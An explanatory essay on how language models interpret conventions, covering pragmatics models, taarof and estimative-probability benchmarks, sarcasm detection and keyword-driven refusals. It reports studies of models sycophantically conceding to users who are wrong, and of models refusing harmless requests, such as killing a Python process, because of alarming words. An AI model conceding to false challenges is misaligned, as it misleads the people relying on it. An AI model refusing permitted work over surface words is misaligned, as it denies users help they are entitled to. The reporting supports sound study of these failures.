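The speaker, S₁, chooses an utterance u for an object s by considering its effect on L₀:

S₁(u | s) ∝ exp(α × [log L₀(s | u) − C(u)])

C(u) is the effort of producing the utterance, and α controls how consistently the speaker picks the best one. If α is 1 and all words take the same effort, the speaker uses each word in proportion to the chance that L₀ will understand it. For the blue circle, "circle" scores 1 and "blue" scores 0.5, so the speaker says "circle" two thirds of the time and "blue" one third. For the blue square, "blue" and "square" both score 0.5, so the speaker uses each half the time.

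The pragmatic listener, L₁, applies Bayes' rule to this speaker:

L₁(s | u) ∝ S₁(u | s) × P(s)

A speaker who means the square says "blue" with probability 1/2, and a speaker who means the circle says it with probability 1/3. With equal priors, the listener L₁ who hears "blue" assigns a posterior probability of 0.6 to the square and 0.4 to the circle. The square is more likely because a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle".

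In this basic version both parties use the same dictionary, so it can't represent a disagreement about 04/05. Bergen, Levy and Goodman (2016), in *Pragmatic reasoning through semantic inference*, dropped that restriction by adding what they call lexical uncertainty. The listener now infers the facts and the speaker's lexicon, x, together:

L₁(s, x | u) ∝ S₁(u | s, x) × P(s) × P(x)

For the booking, s is the start date and x is the order of day and month. As in Stalnaker's model, the only possible situations are 4 May with the day first and 5 April with the month first, but each now has a probability. If the word "flat" has already raised P(day first) to 0.86 and the two dates are otherwise equally likely, the listener also gives 4 May a probability of 0.86.

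The same step lets a listener infer how much something must weigh to count as "heavy" for the speaker, or whether "the boxes are heavy" describes each box or the whole stack. It also explains why "I got the car to start" suggests that the car was hard to start and "I started the car" does not, a difference basic RSA can't derive.

Exaggeration and irony need another addition, in which the listener is unsure what question the speaker is answering. If someone says that a coffee cost a million dollars, the listener knows that price is almost impossible and concludes that the coffee was expensive and the speaker is expressing annoyance. Similar reasoning would have kept the colleague from deleting the backups when the engineer jokingly said to, but only if the colleague knew how rarely engineers want their backups deleted.

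Frank and Goodman reported a correlation of 0.99 between RSA's predictions and people's choices. But Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, found that a much simpler listener model did just as well in one-off online games like theirs. This model uses the literal meanings and a prior for which object people are likely to mention, and leaves out the speaker's alternatives. Reasoning about the speaker could have singled out an object in only about 17% of the original test items.

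That is a serious problem for RSA as a description of quick judgements by strangers. It barely affects the calculation about the flat, which doesn't depend on why the writer avoided some other expression. It does suggest that the prior strongly influences the interpretation, so a language model with a poor estimate of who its users are will misread many of them however well it reasons.

### Learning how one partner uses words

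The prior can improve with experience. In Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, a listener keeps beliefs at two levels, one about the lexicon of each partner k, written φₖ, and one about usage in the community, written Θ. After observing some of the partner's language, Dₖ, the listener updates both:

P(φₖ, Θ | Dₖ) ∝ P(Dₖ | φₖ) × P(φₖ | Θ) × P(Θ)

A simplified version with dates shows what the two levels do. A new employee assumes that the share of staff who put the day first is equally likely to be anything from none to all. Then a colleague writes 13/05. The employee is now sure about that colleague, but the probability that the next one puts the day first rises only from 1/2 to 2/3. After five different colleagues have put the day first, it is 6/7. Twenty more dates from the first colleague would leave it at 2/3, since the employee would learn nothing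 from them about anyone else.

Statisticians call this partial pooling. The alternatives are complete pooling, in which the listener uses one lexicon for everybody, and no pooling, in which the listener starts afresh with each new partner. Hawkins and colleagues compared the three in an experiment where 92 people, in groups of four, described tangrams to each of the other members of their group in turn. If people pool completely, they should keep using their short names with the next partner, whereas if they don't pool at all, they should go back to descriptions as long as their first ones.

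People shortened their descriptions while working with each partner and lengthened them by roughly half when a new partner arrived, but their opening descriptions were nearly a fifth shorter with each successive partner. Only partial pooling predicts all of these results. The measurements show how people word descriptions, and the theory assumes that people use the same beliefs to interpret other people's descriptions.

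Communities contain smaller groups, so *Respect the code* (Hawkins, Liu and colleagues, 2021) added a layer between the partner and the population. The researchers assigned 33 groups of four to a red or a blue team, had the members play together, and then asked each person to describe the shapes for a newcomer to their own team and for a newcomer to the other. People used an average of 8.0 words for their own team and 8.9 for the other. The difference was smaller than the researchers had expected, perhaps because a team colour gives people much less reason than a profession or a country does to think that two groups talk differently.

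### Equilibria close to the default meanings

A rival account does without a listener who infers a hidden lexicon. Jacob, Farina and Andreas (2023), in *Regularized Conventions*, treat communication as a coordination game like the date table, but with many more equilibria, including some in which everyone calls blue things purple. To choose among them, the theory makes each party pay for straying from the words' default meanings. The listener maximises:

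u − λ × KL(π ‖ τ)

Here u is the average rate of success, π is the listener's way of interpreting utterances, and τ is the default way. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. A large λ keeps the listener close to the defaults, while a small λ allows almost any code that works. The speaker has a corresponding objective, and an algorithm adjusts the speaker and listener in turn until they converge.

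The two accounts can disagree about a date. Suppose both parties know only that 60% of people put the month first. A Bayesian reader gives 5 April a probability of 0.6. In the equilibrium account, each party moves towards the more common order because the other does, and the probability of 5 April settles at about 0.68 if λ is 0.5 and 0.87 if λ is 0.25. That makes sense for two people who both know the figures and are trying to coordinate. But a writer in Leeds who has never heard of the other order isn't adjusting to anyone, so a reader who follows the equilibrium becomes more confident for no good reason.

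Jacob and colleagues tested their equilibrium account against people's judgements in four reference games. Its predictions correlated with the judgements at 0.960, compared with 0.951 for RSA and 0.736 for a literal listener. It beat RSA in one game and tied with it in the other three. In a separate task, identifying colours from other people's descriptions, the equilibrium account was right 83.6% of the time, RSA 83.4% and a literal listener 83.3%.

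Differences this small aren't enough to choose between the theories. The equilibrium account has one clear success in explaining "I got the car to start" without assuming any uncertainty about the lexicon. But it doesn't yet cover learning from a partner. The 2024 version of *Regularized Conventions* mentions conventions that form over repeated rounds only as a possible application. The hierarchical account is more useful for a model that has seen a user write 13/05 and must now interpret 04/05.

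### Writing in another group's register

All these inferences can fail when someone from one group writes in another's register. On a forum for Americans living in London, for example, month-first writers might have picked up "flat" from their landlords and use it with probability 0.8 instead of 0.1. With the same prior of 0.4, the posterior for day first is then 0.36/0.84, or about 0.43, so the word is almost useless as a cue to date order.

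The mistake can matter more in medicine. A patient who has spent a week reading about an injury may write "contusion", as a clinician would. If a model infers from this that the user is a clinician, and the patient then says a test "came back positive", the model will take this to mean that the test found the condition, when the patient may mean that the news was good.

Hawkins and colleagues assume for simplicity that each person belongs to one group and that everyone knows which. They acknowledge that real people belong to several groups, and that switching between codes lets someone pass as a member of more than one. They also predict that people of lower status will overuse jargon to signal that they belong. If so, jargon is weaker evidence of membership when the speaker has more to gain from seeming to be a member.

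Inferring each convention from the cues closest to it is safer than inferring them all from one judgment about the writer. A date written 13/05 earlier in the thread is good evidence that the writer puts the day first, even if their vocabulary suggests otherwise. A patient's account of how they feel about a result is better evidence of what they mean by "positive" than their use of the word "contusion". Identifying the speaker once and interpreting every word accordingly, as listeners did in the accent experiments, takes less effort but leads to misinterpreting people who mix conventions.

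### When the user says which convention holds

Users can also state the convention. If someone writes "I put the day first", a model should read their later dates that way, because people decide what they mean by their own words. Even an odd rule, such as calling the weekly meeting "Tuesday" whatever day it falls on, applies for the rest of the conversation once the user has stated it.

A claim about the convention used in an existing message can be false. Suppose an insurance customer says that 2026-05-04 on an old form meant 5 April, because their office writes the year, then the day, then the month. Perhaps one office in a hundred uses this order. Assume that a customer from such an office would mention it 90% of the time. The probability that the claim is true then depends on how often customers from other offices would make the same claim.

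| How often people make the claim when it is false | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.99 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.48 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.08 |

Hardly anyone would invent such a rule with nothing at stake, so the top row applies and the model should believe the customer. If the deadline for claims was 30 April, the customer could gain money by inventing the rule, and the lower rows become more realistic. High stakes are therefore a reason for more caution about a bare assertion, because they make it both more likely to be false and more harmful to believe if it is.

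People seem to take incentives into account in a similar way. *Epistemic Vigilance*, by Sperber, Clément and colleagues, argues that humans have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation, while Michaelian's *The Evolution of Testimony* defends a more trusting picture of communication. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites research in which a Bayesian extension of RSA best captured how people decide how much advice to accept. It also cites evidence that listeners don't guard against speakers who exploit their pragmatic inferences, which suggests that a planted cue may mislead people who would be suspicious of an open assertion.

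Evidence on how language models treat such claims comes from disputes over facts and account changes, so it applies to conventions only by analogy. In *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026), simulated users challenged seven models' answers, sometimes rightly and sometimes wrongly. Llama 3.3 70B conceded at least 96% of the time whether the user was right or wrong. Two versions of GPT-6 Luna conceded to wrong users at most 25% of the time and were by far the best at telling valid challenges from invalid ones. When users cited a textbook that the model couldn't look up, five of the seven models became more likely to concede and four of them became worse at telling the challenges apart.

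Telling a model to be careful did not solve this. Basta and colleagues instructed three models to change an answer only if the reasons for changing it held up when reconsidered. When users claimed authority, the instruction reduced how often Llama gave in to wrong users from 97% to 11%, but also reduced how often it accepted correct challenges from 99% to 38%. Models did better when they had something to check. In a customer-service test, they were allowed to change an account only after a system message confirmed the user's identity. Five of seven models never made an unauthorised change, and they carried out at least 98% of the verified requests.

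A sensible rule is to let a user's assertion about a convention settle what a request means, but not whether the model should carry it out. The model can use the convention to restate the request in ordinary words, then treat the restatement as if the user had written it. If "archive" means "delete permanently" in some office, a request to archive the client files needs the same permission as a request to delete them. The rule also protects honest users. If someone says their team uses "drop" to mean "hide" and asks the model to drop a table, they want it hidden, but running the database's DROP command would destroy it.

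Users have no such authority over what other people meant. Suppose a user is setting reminders for a relative's tablets and says that "q.d." on the prescription means four times a day. In standard medical usage it means once a day, and "q.i.d." means four times. The user probably believes this claim, but the two abbreviations are easy to mix up, and doing so here could quadruple the dose. The claim is only weak evidence about what the prescriber meant, so the model should ask the user to check with a pharmacist before it sets any reminders.

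## How well models recognise when a convention applies

A model recognises when a convention applies only if it follows the convention where it holds and leaves it alone elsewhere. A host who always offers food a third time will feed every guest who was refusing out of politeness, and will also pester every guest who was full. Anyone who tested that host on polite refusers alone would record a perfect score. A fair test needs both kinds of guest, and a simple measure compares them:

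discrimination = P(follows the convention | it holds) − P(follows it | it does not hold)

The persistent host scores 1 − 1 = 0, and a host who never offers twice scores 0 − 0 = 0. A host who reads every guest correctly scores 1. Researchers sometimes leave out one of the two kinds of case, and a model can then raise its score just by following the convention more often.

### Persian taarof

In Iran, a custom called taarof governs offers, refusals, compliments and who goes through a door first. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 450 short role plays set there. Each gives the place, the two people's roles, some background and the other person's last line, and the model writes the reply. For example, when a taxi driver says "Be my guest this time" at the end of a ride, a passenger who knows the custom insists on paying.

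Custom calls for taarof in about 70% of the scenarios and discourages it in the rest. The two kinds can look similar. For example, an employee whose boss offers a coffee should decline at first, but a chief executive whose employee has brought a traditional tea for everyone should accept, because declining could seem disrespectful. GPT-4 judged each reply against a written description of the expected behaviour, and its verdicts matched human verdicts on 94% of a sample of 50.

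The researchers tested five models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 trained further on Persian. They also gave 30 of the scenarios to 33 people, 11 in each of the groups below. Heritage speakers are people who learned Persian from their families while living elsewhere.

| | Correct where taarof is expected | Correct where it is out of place |
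|---|---|---|
| **Native speakers** | 82% | 91% |
| **Heritage speakers** | 60% | 87% |
| **Non-Iranians** | 42% | 82% |
| **Five models** | 34–42% | 76–93% |

When custom called for taarof, the models scored at least 40 points below native speakers and no better than people with no Iranian background. When it did not, the gap was at most about 15 points, and the best model scored slightly above the native speakers. The smaller gap is weak evidence that the models recognise when taarof applies, because a model with no knowledge of the custom would also respond correctly in those situations, for example by accepting an offer of tea.

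General politeness did not help much with taarof. An automatic politeness classifier rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as at least somewhat polite, but only 41.7% of them did what the custom required. For example, when a colleague offers to share lunch, replying "Thank you so much, I'd love to try some" is polite but breaks the rules of taarof.

The models also used cues unevenly. The words "in Iran" are the clearest sign of which custom applies, yet removing them barely changed the results of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, while Llama 3's score fell 11.7 points. Writing the scenarios in Persian helped every model, and raised DeepSeek V3's score from 36.6% to 68.6%. But these figures cover only scenarios that call for taarof, so a model that simply became more ceremonious in Persian would show the same gain.

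GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored about 13 points higher when the other person was a woman, and sometimes gave as a reason that men should pay or that a woman shouldn't be left alone. The expected behaviour was the same for both sexes, so the models reached some of their correct replies by applying the wrong rule.

Gohari Sadr and colleagues then tried to teach Llama 3 the custom. Putting twelve worked examples in the prompt raised its accuracy from 37% to 58% in scenarios where taarof was expected, so it already had some knowledge that it wasn't using. They also trained one version on 345 of the scenarios by fine-tuning it on good replies, and another by using direct preference optimisation on pairs of good and bad replies to the same scenario. They tested both versions on the other 105 scenarios. The published percentages imply that 78 of these called for taarof and 27 did not.

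| | Taarof where expected | Taarof where out of place | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 37% | 37% | 0.00 |
| **After fine-tuning on good replies** | 59% | 22% | 0.37 |
| **After preference training** | 79% | 30% | 0.50 |

The middle column counts every wrong reply as misplaced taarof, although a reply can go wrong in other ways. Even so, the table shows that training did more than raise the rate of taarof. The model with preference training was right in 19 of the 27 cases where taarof was out of place, whereas a model that used taarof 79% of the time regardless of the scenario would have been right in about 6.

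There is less evidence that Llama 3 got better at leaving taarof out when it didn't apply. It was right in 17 of those 27 cases before training, 19 after preference training and 21 after fine-tuning, an improvement of only two to four scenarios. The starting figure was also unusually low. On the training scenarios, the model got 87% of such cases right before training and 86% after preference training. The safest conclusion is that preference training roughly doubled the appropriate use of taarof without increasing its inappropriate use.

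In 44% of the test cases that call for taarof, the model has to start the ritual itself, which tests how it writes more than how it interprets someone else. All the scenarios are set in Iran, so the results don't show whether the trained model would wrongly use taarof elsewhere.

Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat (2026) tested judgement more directly in *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models*. They wrote pairs of scenarios about 81 Persian customs and superstitions. In one scenario, someone follows the custom, and in the other, someone breaks it in a way that would seem normal elsewhere. The model has to say whether the behaviour is right.

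Llama 3.1 8B accepted 63% of the correct behaviour and 27% of the violations, a discrimination of 0.36. Dorna2, a version of the same model with extra pretraining on Persian text, accepted 91% and 70%, a discrimination of 0.21. Dorna2 scored higher on correct behaviour because it accepted more behaviour of both kinds, and it was worse at telling them apart. Five of the other models also accepted correct behaviour far more often than they rejected violations. Some approved of both standing up when elders arrive and staying seated for comfort.

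All seven models were better at answering factual questions about Persian culture than at applying that kind of knowledge to a situation, by 21 points on average. The training on role plays suggests a possible reason. Persian text mostly records people following their customs, whereas the role plays and the paired replies showed Llama 3 when the custom doesn't apply. But the two studies used different tests, and neither included a model released in 2026, so they are more useful for designing tests of taarof than for judging what current models can do.

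### Words with a stipulated meaning

Unlike taarof, which a reader has to infer from the setting, a glossary states its convention outright. Even after a model has read the definition, the word's ordinary meaning still competes with the new one. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) measured how strongly it competes.

The method borrows from the Stroop task in psychology, in which people are slow to name the colour of the ink when the word "red" is in blue. In one of Wang's prompts, a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest", and the model has to complete a sentence giving a word related to "doctor", using only the glossary. The target is "forest", and the distractor, which fits the ordinary meaning, is "hospital". For each prompt x, Wang computed a margin:

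S(x) = log P(target | x) − log P(distractor | x)

A neutral version of the prompt replaces "doctor" with a word that has no strong link to hospitals, such as "class", and leaves everything else alone. Interference is the difference between the two margins:

Δ = S(neutral) − S(conflict)

Because the target and distractor are the same in both prompts, Δ isolates the effect of the familiar word. For Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the margin was 16.78 when the glossary redefined "class" and 8.03 when it redefined "doctor", so Δ was 8.75. Averaging over six neutral words gave a Δ of 8.61.

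The logarithms are natural, so a margin of 16.78 means the model gave "forest" about 19 million times the probability of "hospital". With "doctor", the ratio was about 3,000 to 1. The ordinary meaning had cut the odds by a factor of more than 6,000, but the model would still have answered "forest", so a test that checked only the answer would have missed this effect.

"Doctor" is an extreme case. Wang tested 11 model versions from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families on 176 words, each in four kinds of prompt. Average interference was positive for all 11, but ranged only from 1.31 to 2.71, which reduces the odds by a factor of about 4 to 15. About a fifth of individual cases showed no interference. The amount of interference depended on the kind of redefinition.

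| Kind of redefinition | Example | Average interference |
|---|---|---|
| **Arbitrary** | "apple" means "river" | 3.97 |
| **One of several existing senses or names** | "jaguar" means "car" | 2.66 |
| **Technical** | "thread" means "process" | 2.54 |
| **Opposite** | "small" means "big" | 1.16 |

The technical cases are closest to a real glossary, and interference was also weakest (1.75) when the prompt presented the definition as a convention in a technical document. Interference was 3.15 when the prompt presented the definition as a rule in a game. It was greater for words with stronger ordinary associations, except with opposites. Someone drafting a glossary for a model would therefore do better to coin a term than to redefine a common word such as "doctor".

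A definition sets a term's meaning, so Bayes' rule, under which a strong prior can outweigh weak evidence, doesn't justify this interference. In a contract that defines "month" as thirty days, the word means thirty days even in February. Wang suggests that treating a definition as uncertain evidence and blending it with prior associations could produce this interference, though the experiments don't show that models work this way.

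Wang also looked for what would restore the lost margin, using activation patching on five models with one to two billion parameters. Activations are the lists of numbers that represent each word at each layer as a model processes a prompt. Patching copies some of them from one run of the model into another to see how the output changes. The test items gave a word the meaning of its opposite, so that in a typical item "small" means "big" and the distractor is "tiny".

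The patch copied activations from the neutral prompt into the conflict prompt at three places: the word being defined, the new meaning given in the definition, and the defined word where it reappeared in the question. This restored 92% to 106% of the lost margin. Wang then kept two of the copied activations and took the one for the new meaning from a different item. Recovery fell in all 142 cases. The results for Gemma 2 2B explain this drop in terms of logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.

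| Source of the activation for the new meaning | Change in target's score | Change in distractor's score | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Same item** | +0.17 | −3.72 | +3.89 |
| **Different item** | −8.04 | −6.02 | −2.03 |

Patching in the activation from a different item lowered the familiar word's score more than patching in the matching one did. The margin still got worse because the new meaning's score fell even further. The same thing happened in the other four models. Lowering the score of "tiny" is therefore not enough to make a model follow the definition if the score of "big" falls too. A developer who measured only the drop in the familiar word's score would wrongly conclude that the mismatched activation worked better.

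The activation from a different item usually carried a different new meaning too, so the patch may have failed because it brought in the wrong word rather than because it broke the link between the word and its definition. Wang notes that separating these two explanations would require items with the same target.

The models all had at most about nine billion parameters and came out in 2024 or earlier, and the prompts were only a few lines long. Larger and instruction-tuned models showed less interference, which suggests but does not establish that the largest current models show less of it. Wang also tested only passages where the definition applied. A model that recognises the scope of a glossary must go back to associating doctors with hospitals when it reads the next document, and the experiment did not test this.

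### "Likely" in conversation, climate science and intelligence

A glossary is usually in the same document as the words it defines, but the definition of "likely" can be hundreds of pages away or in a different publication. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives its authors a numerical range for "likely" and each similar term, and *ClimateX* (2023) reproduces these ranges. Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets different ranges for American intelligence analysts. Ordinary conversation has no set ranges, but researchers have asked people what number they have in mind for each term. The medians below come from a survey listed in *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022).

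| | Ordinary use (median) | IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Very likely** | 90% (for "highly likely") | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| **Likely** | 70% | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| **Unlikely** | 20% | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| **Very unlikely** | 5% (for "highly unlikely") | 0–10% | 5–20% |

An intelligence analyst calls an event with a 60% chance "likely", but an IPCC author can't use the word for a chance that low. A 40% chance is "unlikely" in an intelligence assessment and "about as likely as not" in an IPCC report. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) used another scale, which defined "likely" as 66 to 84% for both people and models.

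The ordinary meaning of a probability expression also varies with context. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) summarises research showing that people take the same expression to mean a higher probability when the event is common or when its consequences are severe. A fixed scale is meant to prevent these adjustments, so a reader who makes them in an IPCC report has not recognised that the scale applies.

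According to a headline in USC Viterbi's *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (2026), chatbots use "likely" to mean an 80% probability, while people take it to mean 65%. This is the best-publicised finding on how models use these words, but the experiments behind it are older. They were reported in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) and used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the Chinese model ERNIE-4, which newer systems have long since replaced.

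Evidence on newer models is more reassuring. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models what probability each of eleven expressions conveys. The models included GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4, all from 2026. The researchers compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. On average, the models put the expressions in the same order as people do and agreed closely with people on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For most of the other expressions, the models gave somewhat higher probabilities than people did.

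The largest difference was for "possible", which models put at about 51% and people at about 37%. The human figure is an average across people who disagree, some of whom take "possible" to mean barely more than zero and others about a 50% chance. Models also rated "unlikely" and "improbable" higher than people do. If a user writes that a delay is unlikely, a model with this bias will prepare for it a little more than the user thinks necessary.

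In a second test, Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, had it name a fitting expression, and then asked in a separate query what number that expression meant. GPT-5.5's answers were within 4.5 points of the original on average. Always answering 50 would give an average error of 25 points, and four small models, including GPT-5.4 nano, did worse. Asking for an explanation usually made a model's answers more consistent, but it made GPT-5.4 nano less consistent about "impossible", and in one explanation the model reversed the scale and answered 90%.

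So the strongest models have a consistent scale that is fairly close to the ordinary human one. This doesn't show that they know when another scale applies, because Petridis and colleagues presented the expressions without any context. A model that read "likely" the same way everywhere would have done just as well.

In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) varied the context. They gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, sets of simulated predictions about floods, cancer, a severe drug allergy, gambling, restaurants or a hike to see the northern lights, and had them choose among seven terms that also appear in the IPCC scale. The models mostly chose the same term when given the same input again, but they sometimes used a stronger term for a lower probability, and the topic alone could change their choice. When the researchers supplied the most probable value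 instead of having the models work it out from samples, the topic mattered less, but the models still chose terms poorly.

It is hard to say whether sensitivity to the topic is a fault here. It would be under the IPCC's scale, where 70% is "likely" for floods and restaurants alike, but in ordinary speech people adjust for the topic too. The researchers didn't tell the models which convention to use, and they scored each model on whether its own choices were in a consistent order, so a model could get full marks with ranges that climate scientists would reject. The experiment also tested how models write these words, not how they read them.

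Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, gave models and people sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked how probable Sonia thought rain was. When the models couldn't know whether the statement was true, seven of the ten gave answers much like those of 94 people. When they could know, as with a claim about the capital of Peru, the models gave a higher number if the statement was true and a lower one if it was false, although the speaker had used the same word. People did this too, but much less.

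The bias matters for conventions because a term on a fixed scale conveys its author's judgment. If a climate report calls an outcome "likely" and a model has learned from other text to give that outcome a lower probability, the model may report less confidence than the authors expressed. The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier, and Petridis and colleagues deliberately left out speakers and statements, so their results don't show whether newer models have the same bias.

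Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, studied how models express doubt about their own answers. They compiled the values people typically assign to 115 expressions and used them to predict when GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 would be wrong. The predictions beat chance in seven of eight combinations of model and test, and improved when the researchers fitted separate values to each model. So a model's "likely" can follow its own convention, which a reader can learn only from that model's record of right and wrong answers.

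None of these studies tests recognition directly, by putting the same sentence containing "likely" into a climate assessment, an intelligence briefing and a message between friends and checking whether the probability the model assigns to the word changes. For now, a company whose users need the IPCC's meaning would be wise to put the IPCC's ranges in the system prompt, which stipulates the meaning instead of leaving the model to infer it.

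### Sarcasm across varieties of English

The signs of sarcasm differ between countries, and no document defines them. Singh, Srirag and Joshi (2025), in *Nek Minit*, collected 150 sarcastic texts in each of American, Australian and Indian English. They prompted two open models to decide whether each text was sarcastic and, if so, to explain it. The models could answer that more context was needed, which counted as an error. The table gives the share of texts that the models identified as sarcastic.

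| | American | Australian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 3 12B, plain instruction** | 97% | 70% | 59% |
| **Gemma 3 12B, with country named** | – | 72% | 61% |
| **Gemma 3 12B, five reasoning steps** | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| **Llama 3.2 3B, plain instruction** | 61% | 55% | 49% |
| **Llama 3.2 3B, five reasoning steps** | 90% | 92% | 79% |

Naming the country made little difference to Gemma, just as adding "in Iran" made little difference to the larger models in the taarof test. A model can be told where a text comes from and still lack information about what people there find ridiculous. Letting Gemma search the web helped far more with the Indian texts, raising its score from 59% to 85%. The number of these texts on which it asked for more context fell from 43 under the plain instruction to 4 with search.

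The five reasoning steps produced the largest gains, but every text in the test was sarcastic, so a program that always answered "sarcastic" would have scored 100% in all three columns. One of the steps also has the model draft an explanation of the sarcasm before deciding whether there is any. The model may therefore have become more inclined to label any text sarcastic, rather than better at detecting sarcasm, and the study included no sincere texts to test this. The gap between countries is also uncertain, because the texts came from different collections and averaged 48 words for Australia, 19 for the United States and 14 for India.

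Unfamiliar vocabulary adds to the difficulty, because a model that doesn't know a word can't tell whether the writer is using it seriously. *Far Out* (2026) reports that models still struggle with slang specific to a variety of English, particularly Australian. Its Indian examples include "prepone", which means to move something to an earlier time.

Achi (2026), in *The Register Gap*, adds the missing control by using the same sentence in contexts that change its meaning. In Nigerian Pidgin, "You don try well well" is warm praise at a graduation, but scathing when a customer says it to a mechanic who has returned a car with the same fault for the third time. Achi wrote 30 items, some of them in pairs like this, and tested GPT-5 and two versions of Gemini 2.5.

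Gemini 2.5 Flash identified what the speaker was doing in 26 of the 30 items, both with and without detailed guidance. Without guidance, it named the register correctly in only 10, often confusing Nigerian English, Pidgin and mixtures of the two. With guidance, it named 22 correctly. The model evidently didn't need the right name for the variety to understand the remark, probably because each item came with a clear description of the situation, which social media posts rarely have. In ten items, the surface wording suggested the opposite of the speaker's intent, and Gemini got eight of those right without guidance and nine with it.

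These numbers are too small to rank models, and Achi, who designed the scheme for a commercial media-monitoring product, alone decided the correct answers. One item is still useful because it rewards an answer that Singh and colleagues would have marked down in the sarcasm test. It gives only the words "Dem don start again", and the correct answer is that there isn't enough information to judge.

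### When people disagree about the right reading

Some remarks have no single correct reading, even in context. *CEI* (Chun, Sussman and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 scenarios involving sarcasm, passive aggression, strategic politeness, deflection or mixed signals. Three trained students read each one and chose the speaker's main emotion from a list of eight. In one scenario, a person whose sibling keeps going out and leaving them to cook says, "I can make dinner again, don't worry about me." One student chose sadness, one surprise and one joy.

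All three students agreed on only 14% of the scenarios, and on 31% they gave three different answers. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree, ranged from 0.06 for deflection to 0.25 for sarcasm. Even when the students gave three different answers, in 40% of cases they agreed on whether the feeling was pleasant, unpleasant or neutral, nearly always that it was unpleasant.

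Chun and colleagues tested seven models, none of them from 2026. The best matched the final label 25% of the time, against 12.5% for random guessing. The researchers compare this with a human figure of 54%, but that is the share of scenarios on which exactly two of the three students agreed, so it isn't a score on the same task. Individual students matched the final label 61% of the time, though their own votes helped decide it.

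A fairer comparison is how often two students chose the same emotion, which the published counts imply was about 32% of the time. A student who had no part in the vote would probably match the majority label somewhat more often than that, because a majority label is easier to match than one person's choice. Even so, the gap between models and people is likely to be much smaller than the gap between 25% and 54%. The researchers also counted as wrong the 12% of replies that their software couldn't parse.

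The models did worst on sarcasm, averaging 15%, although people agreed most on that category. The low score doesn't necessarily show that the models missed the sarcasm, because the task was to name a feeling. In one item, a programmer wipes out most of a day's work and a teammate says, "Well, that went... great." All three students chose sadness, so a model that answered "anger" would have failed the item even if it had recognised the sarcasm. Ten times, a model gave "sarcasm" itself as the emotion, and the researchers converted it to "disgust".

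Where readers disagree this much, scoring against a single label penalises models for giving answers that many people would give. Belem and colleagues avoided this in their study of "likely" by scoring each answer by the share of people who chose it. The same method would suit indirect speech. In the dinner scenario, sadness, surprise and joy would each get a third of a point, and trust would score zero.

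## What suppression removes and what it leaves

A developer whose model keeps misapplying a convention may be tempted to remove the convention altogether. The argument against doing so has four premises:

1. The convention has legitimate uses in some contexts.
2. Suppression acts on surface features, such as particular words, that legitimate and unwanted uses share.
3. It therefore sacrifices legitimate uses, or misses unwanted ones that look different.
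4. A model can learn well enough when the convention applies.

If all four are true, the developer should teach the model the condition instead. Most of the evidence on the first three comes from attempts to stop models from helping with crimes or producing abuse, so much of it concerns what models write or refuse to do rather than how they read.

Conventions with legitimate uses are easy to find. Programmers kill processes, Americans write the month first, and friends insult one another affectionately. The harm from suppressing such conventions is harder to estimate, because it depends on how far the surface features of legitimate and unwanted uses overlap. A rule that refuses every request containing "kill" treats a programmer and a poisoner alike, so it scores 0 for discrimination among those requests, as does a host who always offers food a third time. Over all requests, the rule can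 still beat chance if the word appears more often in dangerous requests than in harmless ones.

### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

In 2023, Paul Röttger and colleagues released XSTest, a set of handwritten prompts that includes harmless requests with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) extends the idea with 580 safe and unsafe prompts. It marks the words that might cause a refusal and counts partial refusals separately from full ones.

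A model that refuses a harmless request containing an alarming word may be reacting to something other than that word. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) tested the word's effect by changing the training data. The researchers started with 256 harmful requests and made five versions of the training set, one each for "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". In each version, they added an explicit statement of refusal only to the 51 or so responses whose requests contained that version's word. The other responses gave a rationale without that statement. The researchers then tried the resulting models on 250 requests that sounded harmful but weren't, 50 for each word. Around fifty examples were enough to make each model comply less often with harmless requests containing its own word, while it complied about as often as before with the rest.

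Finished models show the same dependence to varying degrees. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) collected harmless requests that eight open models refused, then replaced one word in each with a synonym that had no harmful associations. Refusals fell by between 3 and 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing an unimportant word changed the rate by at most 2 points. Since the models had originally refused these requests, a drop of 3 points means that a single word explains very little of the refusal in some models. Zhang and colleagues chose the word with a procedure designed to find an influential one, so an arbitrary alarming word would probably matter less.

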